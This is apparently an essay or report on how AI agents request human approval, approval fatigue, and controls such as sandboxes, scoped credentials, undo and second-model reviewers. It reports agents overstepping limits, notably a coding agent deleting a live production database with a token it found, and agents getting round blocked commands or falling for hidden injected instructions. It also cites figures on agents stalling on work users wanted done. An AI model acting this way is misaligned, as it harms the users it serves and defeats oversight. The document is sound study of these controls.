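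A stop can also show that the agent can detect its own limits, which helps people decide when to step in. The chatbot that disclosed what it could handle gained users for this reason. In robotics, *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) found that people helped a robot more readily when it explained what it could not do. Explaining what it intended to do did not have this effect.

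The same admission can make an agent look incompetent, especially if it asks something it should already know. A clerk who sees the order number at the top of the screen will think less of an agent that asks for it. The evidence on this is thin. *VADER* (2024) describes earlier findings as unclear on whether asking for help makes a robot seem less capable. In its own experiment, people rated a robot that asked for help worse on timeliness than one that never asked, probably because the robot that asked took so long to decide. A late request can be worse than none if the person has already noticed the problem and is waiting for the agent to catch up.

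Requests can also be unnecessary, and research on false alarms suggests how people respond to them. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, people worked on another task while receiving alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, so those with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them, including real ones. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms hurt performance more than missed problems did. Both made people depend less on the system when it was silent, but false alarms also made them less responsive when it raised an alarm.

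This means that an agent following the threshold rule can seem to raise too many false alarms even when it asks exactly as often as it should. In the earlier example of a $2 review and a $200 error, an agent that is right 95% of the time on some type of case should ask every time, yet 19 out of 20 of those requests will prove unnecessary. Someone who treated these requests like the alarms in Bliss's experiment would take only about one in twenty seriously.

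People may trust an agent more if they can see why it asked. In a driving simulator study, also from 2007, Monica Lees and John Lee found that random collision warnings lowered drivers' trust and made them respond less. Warnings about situations that looked dangerous but turned out to be harmless had the opposite effect. An approval request that reads "third claim from this address in a month" may likewise increase a returns manager's trust in the agent, even if the claim is genuine. A request that reads "approve refund of €120?" doesn't help the manager judge whether the agent had a good reason to ask.

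When an agent asks a student about an email to a professor, the request would be useful even if the agent never made mistakes, since the student might want to say something else. Such a request seldom feels like a false alarm, because its purpose is to let the person decide.

### Which stops people welcome

An agent has the most reason to stop and ask before an action that is irreversible and visible to outsiders. The OpenClaw study can't separate the effects of these two features because the email had both, and Pochampally and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies them independently. Magentic-UI's users similarly wanted to approve payments and emails but not additions to a shopping cart. No experiment described here shows what people want when an action is visible but easy to correct, such as sending a calendar invitation, or irreversible but internal, such as deleting old logs.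 In those cases, the harm an error would do is a better guide than a guess about people's feelings.

For changes that are easy to undo and stay inside the organisation, a notice is often enough, and it doesn't hold up the agent. A notice would have suited the unexpected schedule file, since the students rated their wish to be asked for approval on that task at only 2.55 out of 5.

A question is relevant if different answers would lead to different work. An agent might ask a customer whether she wants a refund or a larger lamp, which is relevant, or whether she is sure she wants help, which is not. However, people check the result less after an agent asks good questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should make additional checks on the topics it has asked about. For example, after the customer picks the larger lamp, the refund agent could confirm the delivery address and the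 stock level before it sends anything.

The evidence on frequency favours a few well-chosen stops. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 81% of people preferred intermediate checks to a single one at the end, but no task had more than 16 steps. In the group chat, asking about every message earned less trust than asking only about the risky ones. Current agents may still be too hesitant for users who have delegated fully. When Oh and colleagues tested nine AI models in simulated multi-day scenarios, the models never made a valid attempt to act in 77% of the cases where the user wanted them to go ahead. For Claude Opus 5, the figure was 46%. Some of these failures may be due to a lack of ability rather than caution, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning.

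An agent also doesn't have to send every request immediately. In the same paper's human study, readers considered work that the user hadn't asked for and that would take ten minutes to review. Even when no deadline was at risk, 64% preferred the agent to do the work overnight and present it in the morning. One reader disagreed because nobody could correct the agent overnight if it went wrong. That is a good reason for an agent to ask at once when later steps depend on the answer, and to save its other questions for later.

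Experience probably changes what people want from an agent, but the evidence is indirect. In He and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its actions matched the results less well. Experienced users may therefore ask for fewer stops without being better at judging when a stop is unnecessary. The students in the OpenClaw study had used agents a few times at most, and might tire of approving emails after a month.

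Early impressions can last. In *Missing Pieces*, the drivers' trust at the end of the study still depended partly on how accurate the tool had seemed on the first day. The shop could therefore start its agent on damaged-parcel claims, which it gets right 99% of the time, and have it show the returns manager each customer message before sending it. Once she has seen enough messages, she can decide which kinds the agent may send without her review.

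## Do people go on reading the requests they approve?

Habituation is the gradual weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. People who move in next to a railway line soon stop noticing the trains. Using eye tracking, brain scans and field experiments, Anthony Vance and colleagues found in 2018 that people also paid less attention to security warnings as they saw them more often.

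People tend to respond to an agent's approval requests in the same way. When the refund agent sends the returns manager its first request, she opens the photograph, looks up the order and reads the customer's earlier claims. The claim is genuine, and so are the next forty. The requests all look alike, and reading them has never changed her answer. After two weeks, she only glances at the amount before approving. Researchers call this decline in attention approval fatigue. The shop's records don't show it, because a person still approves every large refund.

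Approval fatigue makes approval requests less useful. In the earlier example of a $2 review and a $200 error, an agent that is right 96% of the time should stop asking once the reviewer catches fewer than one in four of its bad proposals, because the reviews then cost the shop more than the errors they prevent.

### What an approval rate can show

The best-known figure on approval fatigue comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of these requests.

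The share of requests that Claude Code's users approve doesn't measure how often they make mistakes. Most requests are for harmless things, such as running a test, and a careful reader should approve them. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. Someone who reads every request and rejects only the harmful ones would approve 99%, which is more than Claude Code's users do. Rejecting 7% at random, without reading any, would mean approving 93%, including 93% of the harmful ones. To interpret the users' approval rate, we would need to know how many requests were harmful and how many of the harmful ones users approved.

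Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer, higher figure. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people click through permission requests by reflex. The rejected plans do show that users are willing to refuse, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may want a different design and still have no opinion on how the agent lists the files in a folder.

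A better way to measure attention is to send people a request that they ought to refuse. For an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The table shows how the result varied with the length of the session, and what it would mean for the threshold rule:

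| Point in the session | Dangerous commands caught | Ask only if the agent is less likely to be right than (with a $2 review and a $200 error) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | about 17% | 94% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 93% |
| After 50 or more requests | about 5% | 80% |

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and a developer whose own files were at risk would probably catch more. The testers who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition.

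Even when testers had seen few requests in a session, they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Repetition within the session can explain the later fall to 5%, but not the low starting rate. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking approve from their own work.

### When reading is not enough

Sometimes a person reads the request and still can't see what is wrong with it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. The problem is how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

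Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
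| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The much larger fall from 55.0% to 32.5% came from giving people more information. Twelve decisions are too few to tire most people, so approving a bad action doesn't prove that someone has stopped reading.

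These volunteers probably paid more attention than ordinary users, because half of what they saw was unsafe. The fuller requests took about twice as long to judge, and people rated them much more demanding. A company that lengthens its requests this way may therefore tire its reviewers sooner, unless it also sends fewer requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and linked 105 of them to the way people review actions. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect of the action clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. Because the collection covers only reported cases, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage. It does suggest that people turn off approval requests when they get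 too many uninformative ones.

### Trust, fatigue or a better way of supervising?

Many people switch the requests off as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

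Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it stops.

Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explains both trends, whereas fatigue alone would not lead people to interrupt more.

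But there are other explanations for the interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Someone who has switched off the requests also has no other way to stop an action, so interruptions could rise even if people watched less closely. Most of the common reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, people wanted to supply technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

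Trust probably explains part of the rise in automatic approval. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. People who found the agent unreliable probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would also make the experienced group more trusting.

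There are also signs of fatigue. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Users started 25% of interactive sessions with the requests bypassed. Many users went much further than the expected step of switching off requests for tasks they trusted the agent with. A large share of the rules they wrote to let commands run without asking were broad enough to allow nearly any command. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer an automated reviewer for people who would otherwise bypass the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version.

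The data fit a mixture of all three explanations, but they don't show whether the experienced users' method is safer. Finding out would require comparing how much harm each method prevents, and the answer surely depends on the action. A developer who notices a bad code change a minute later can reverse it, but can't take back an email that was sent a minute ago.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the list of Anthropic's findings that Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The most common reason for a stop was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. A choice may hold people's attention better than a permission request, because no single answer is nearly always right. But frequent questions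 aren't necessarily well timed, and Anthropic cautions that some may be unnecessary.

### Seven months of code review

Clicks on permission requests leave little public trace. Reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, leave a lot. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used public records from GitHub, a site where developers share code, to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts:

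| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a decision. The reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Response time is measured from when the agent submits its code, so it includes the time the code spends waiting. The increase more likely reflects a growing queue than slower, more careful reading.

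Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation. In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. The agents' pull requests did not get shorter. The reviewers whose approval rates rose the most tended to be the ones who cut back most on comments.

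However, better code would produce nearly the same pattern, because reviewers who read as closely as before would approve it more often and find less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents were updated during the period. The increase was also clear only for GitHub Copilot, whose approval rate rose by 9.1 points among its repeat reviewers. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be chance.

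The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, and found that experience mattered more. This is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation, because updates reach all reviewers at the same time. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would raise approvals even if they read requests as carefully as before.

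Even in the last tenth, reviewers withheld approval more often than they gave it, and 28% of them became less approving over time, so the reviews had not become a formality. A company could check whether its own reviewers are getting careless by counting the faults that turn up after approval. A higher approval rate is a problem if code approved in a reviewer's sixth month contains more faults than code approved in the first, but it is probably justified by the agent's work if the later code contains fewer.

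### What developers say they read

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on this topic. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

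The interviews suggest why. One developer said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another found that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third described having three hours to deliver something and deciding to read nothing, test the result and ship it.

People tend to overstate how careful they are, so Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher. The volunteers also came mostly from professional networks and online communities, so they may have had stronger views on the subject than most developers.

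The survey also shows that people check some requests more carefully than others. Of the respondents, 76.6% looked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This is roughly what the threshold rule recommends, but it works only if people can tell at a glance which requests are risky, and a risky request can look as dull as "python3 setup.py".

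People who review code carefully can also pay too little attention to the actions they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. They may expect to see any problem in the code later. But if an agent reads a file of passwords or deletes a database, the finished code may show no sign of it.

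Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of risky practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because the heaviest users hear about more incidents and also have more requests to answer.

Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. This is a problem for agents like Hedwig, which learn from past approvals when to ask.

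People who supervise agents may lose skill as well as attention. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight depends on. They draw on earlier research on automation and do not measure the effect in people who supervise agents. If they are right, a holiday would restore the returns manager's attention but not her ability to spot a forged receipt. To keep that skill, she would need to handle some claims herself.

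### Rules that put the decision off

Letting people set rules in advance is one way to reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering emails, a trip to the airport and the end of the trip. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

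One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

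| | Person decides every action | AI model screens first | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests for overreach that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules did about 20 percentage points worse than the group with approval of every action. It did about 14 points worse than the AI-screened group, but that gap was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for testing several comparisons.

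People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made a request, and they then usually approved it. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 went through automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without affecting any of the required work, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

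People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulation, Yan asked them how an agent should handle various actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" for an action that the agent later asked about because of an "ask" rule. They approved the action in 24 of them. People evidently find it harder to refuse a specific request that sounds helpful than to rule out an action in general.

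This result doesn't fit a simple account of fatigue. The people who answered the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreach, and the whole session took only about 11 minutes. Perhaps those who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the dangers, much like the protected drivers in Peltzman's account. Yan's experiment can't test this, because the three designs differed in several ways. The approval rates are also not fully comparable, since people who had set a category to "never" got no requests in it. But this can't explain the whole difference, because more overreach went ahead in the rules group even when the automatic refusals are counted.

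Overreach was not always harmful, either. When the agent offered to phone the airport to confirm the flight, nearly everyone agreed, and some may have been glad of it. Letting the agent read private messages is more worrying. In the group that decided every action, 35% of people allowed it, compared with 74% of those in the rules group who received the request. No real messages or money were at stake, so people might be more cautious with their own.

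Yan suggests that a system could use a person's repeated decisions to propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones, and then have the person confirm it. The confirmation matters if, as Salerno and colleagues warn, some of the repeated approvals were careless.

### When more requests catch fewer mistakes

If reviewers' attention runs out, having an agent ask for approval more often can make it less safe. Emre Turan explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulation of 125 actions by a coding agent. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to be blocked or to need a person's approval. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, lets those below a threshold go ahead, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

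The reviewer in the simulation is perfect at first and then tires. If C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring, the chance of catching a dangerous action after n requests is

r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each request until the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

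A dangerous action can therefore get through in two ways: the guard lets it pass, or the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Escalating more reduces the first problem but makes the second worse. Turan varied the threshold to find the best balance:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
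|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, safety is highest when the guard escalates only some requests. But the result depends on how well the guard chooses those requests, as well as on fatigue. Suppose that during the courier strike the returns manager receives 100 requests in a day instead of 10, and that she tires like Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25. She catches about 56% of the bad claims. If the shop sends her only 50 of the requests, she catches 87% of the bad claims among them. But if it picks those 50 at random, half of the bad claims never reach her, and she catches only about 44% of the total. Sending her 50 requests instead of 100 lets her catch more bad claims only if those 50 contain more than about 64% of them.

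Turan makes clear that the fatigue curve is an assumption. Nobody has fitted it to data from real reviewers, and it leaves out breaks, which presumably restore some attention. The percentages mean little for ordinary work, because two-thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous and many of them were chosen to be hard to judge. Where dangerous actions are rare, the best escalation rate could be much lower.

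In Anthropic's experiment, which is only roughly comparable, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. They lost around 70% of their initial ability, compared with 80% for Turan's reviewer. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas the testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. Sending people like them fewer requests would help, but even when rested they would miss most dangerous commands unless the requests also became easier to judge.

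A company can measure its own reviewers in the same way. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The refund shop could tell its staff to expect similar tests, then add a few false claims each week that can't lead to a payment. If the returns manager catches nine out of ten in the morning but only five out of ten late in the afternoon, the shop should send her fewer requests or have someone else take the later ones.

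## Can limits that interrupt nobody replace approval requests?

If tired reviewers miss most dangerous requests, a company could rely more on limits that don't need a reviewer. An agent with no access to the customer database can't delete it, even if the returns manager carelessly approves the deletion. Narrow credentials, spending caps, sandboxes and lists of allowed actions restrict in advance what the agent can do. Undo lets a company reverse an agent's mistakes after it acts. A second AI model can also take over the reviewer's job of approving or blocking each action, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes.

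### Narrow credentials and spending caps

A credential, such as a password or access token, determines what its holder can do in a computer system. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent used a token that granted far too much power. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes customers who cannot run their businesses without the software.

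*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on a developer's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it had decided that a deletion would help fix an unrelated problem. The token had the widest of Railway's four levels of access, which covered everything in the account. Railway already offered tokens for a single project or environment, but its website made the widest one the easiest to create. Railway later recovered all the data.

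A token that worked only in the staging environment would have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent had decided. An approval request might not have stopped it, because the command identified the database only by a string of letters and digits, and a developer would have had to look up whether that database belonged to staging or the live system.

Narrow credentials take work to maintain, because somebody has to decide what each task needs and issue a new token when the task changes. The company also has to remove broad tokens from any computer where an agent works, since the agent in this case used one that nobody had given it. Railway's newer connection for agents has the user log in through a browser and choose which projects to open to the agent. It issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the disk.

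But a credential that allows right actions also allows wrong ones of the same kind. The refund agent needs permission to pay refunds, and that permission also lets it pay fraudulent claims. A spending cap doesn't stop bad refunds below the limit either, and the shop has to raise the cap as sales grow, or it will start to block good refunds.

### Sandboxes

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs in a sandbox. It can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands there, but it needs approval to use the network or change anything elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and so needed no decision from a person or a second model.

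Running an agent without a sandbox is riskier. In July 2026, some users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access and switched off its protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

Useful work often needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because users must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of mishandled files, 41 of which involved a sandbox that fitted the work badly. Some sandboxes blocked tests or prevented developers from building their programs. The tools then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and people who got this offer repeatedly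 tended to switch the sandbox off. A silent limit that is too tight can therefore bring back approval requests and approval fatigue.

A sandbox also can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones inside it. Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project the agent was working on. In the other 58% of reports, a sandbox around the project folder would not have stopped an agent from overwriting or deleting files.

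### Lists of allowed actions

A developer who is tired of approving the same command can, in seconds, write a rule that always allows it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The lists need upkeep later, as exceptions accumulate. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Claude Code users at three companies for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, said maintaining the lists by hand was tedious, partly because the tool kept rejecting combinations of commands.

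Lists work on the text of a command, which can be a poor guide to its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which developers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it removes only the build folder, while in another it removes the source code and its entire history. An agent can also get around a banned command, because there are many ways to do the same thing. If it can't use the ordinary delete command, it can delete the file with a line of Python. The filesystem study traced 52 of its reports to filters of this kind.

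Narrow rules reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, advises users to allow a specific command that runs a project's tests rather than everything that starts with "python". But many users prefer the convenience of a broad rule. Trębacz and colleagues found one user whose rules always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in "yolo" mode, which skips approval.

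### Undo and staged changes

Undo is useful when nobody can tell in advance whether an action is right. Railway's website already held every deletion for 48 hours so that customers could reverse it, but the interface for programs, which the agent at PocketOS used, had no such delay. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer had asked for help with data deleted on 13 April, and an employee had replied that deletions through this interface were immediate and permanent. By 1 May, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the 48-hour delay covered these deletions too.

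Keeping deleted data for two days costs little more than the storage. But it helps only if somebody notices the deletion within those two days, and a deletion on Friday evening becomes final on Sunday evening. In the filesystem reports that record when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did.

The filesystem study also proposes a system called YoloFS that makes undo automatic for everything an agent does to files. It works in three ways:

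- Staging puts each change in a separate store. The user's real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes.
- Snapshots record the state of the files after every command. The agent sees a list of what the command created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier state.
- Progressive permission covers actions that undo can't help with, such as reading a password. The system asks the person when an agent first tries to open a file that no rule covers, and can apply the answer to later attempts. The rule covers the file itself, so it holds no matter which command the agent uses.

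The researchers gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for tidying up code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in ten projects, and in the other it became suspicious and asked first. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the job. For example, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude Code accepted as a normal way to release software.

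In those three projects, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision, so a careful user could have rejected them. The study didn't test whether real users would, because a program answered all the requests. The final review is also a single large approval request, and a user who has accepted twenty harmless sets of changes may not read the next one.

On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS stopped for permission an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code's ordinary requests. Codex with its sandbox also averaged 0.4, so YoloFS was no better than a good sandbox at avoiding interruptions. Unlike the sandbox, YoloFS also made it possible to recover from damage inside the project.

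### A second model that approves or blocks

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with the judgement of a second AI model. Anthropic introduced it as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The first tier goes ahead unchecked and covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. (Auto mode ignores rules as broad as "allow any Python program".) The second covers edits to files inside the project, which also go ahead because developers normally keep a history of the project and can reverse them. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes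 to files outside the project, and these actions go to the second model.

That model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't lead the second model to a bad decision. It leaves out the results because they may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

The second model first gives a quick yes or no and is tuned to block when in doubt. If it says no, it reasons through the case and decides again. Anthropic measured both steps in March 2026:

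| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Together, the two steps would wrongly block about four of every 1,000 harmless actions. This figure is fairly precise because it comes from a large sample. The 17% miss rate is much less certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

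The second step trades safety for convenience. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, the second step prevents about 810 false blocks over 10,000 actions and lets through about one more harmful action. If that action costs $200, the trade is worthwhile when a false block costs more than about 26 cents. The trade is plausibly worthwhile for a long programming task, but less so for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

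Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

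### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer route rather than a way around the block, so most blocks interrupt nobody. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent can't reach anyone, the session ends.

The limit of 20 is the same however long the session is, so at four false blocks per 1,000 actions, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach it after about 5,000 actions. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, also stops after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Occasional false blocks can't add up to a stop under that rule, however long the agent works.

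Three blocks in a row are a useful warning sign but not complete protection. If an agent tried the same harmful action in three different ways, and the second model had an 83% chance of catching each attempt, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that has blocked an action once is likely to block a similar one.

Auto-review judges only the actions that need to leave Codex's sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' sample of 10,000 actions, 720 did. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of the refused cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times, so Auto-review reduced interruptions by a factor of about 200. In a separate test, it refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach.

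### Does the second model beat a person?

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode's performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so asking them as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, while keeping every interruption in the study.

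An automated check's low price matters as much as its accuracy. If a check costs one cent and catches 83% of harmful actions, and an error costs $200, the check is worth running unless the agent is more than 99.99% likely to be right. For the testers, whose reviews cost $2 each, that threshold was 93%. A company can afford to check almost everything automatically, including actions that wouldn't be worth a person's time.

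Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that would also lower the auto mode percentage.

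The second model adds more protection when the agent itself is easy to fool. Anthropic commissioned a test that hid an attacker's instructions in web pages and other material. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models running with no permission checks, so auto mode had little left to prevent. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated, cut the success rate from 19% to 6%.

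### Permissions nobody wrote down

Independent tests with vaguer tasks give much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the limits of the task unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Of all the actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the second model doesn't check. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file instead. The second model also missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far among those it did check.

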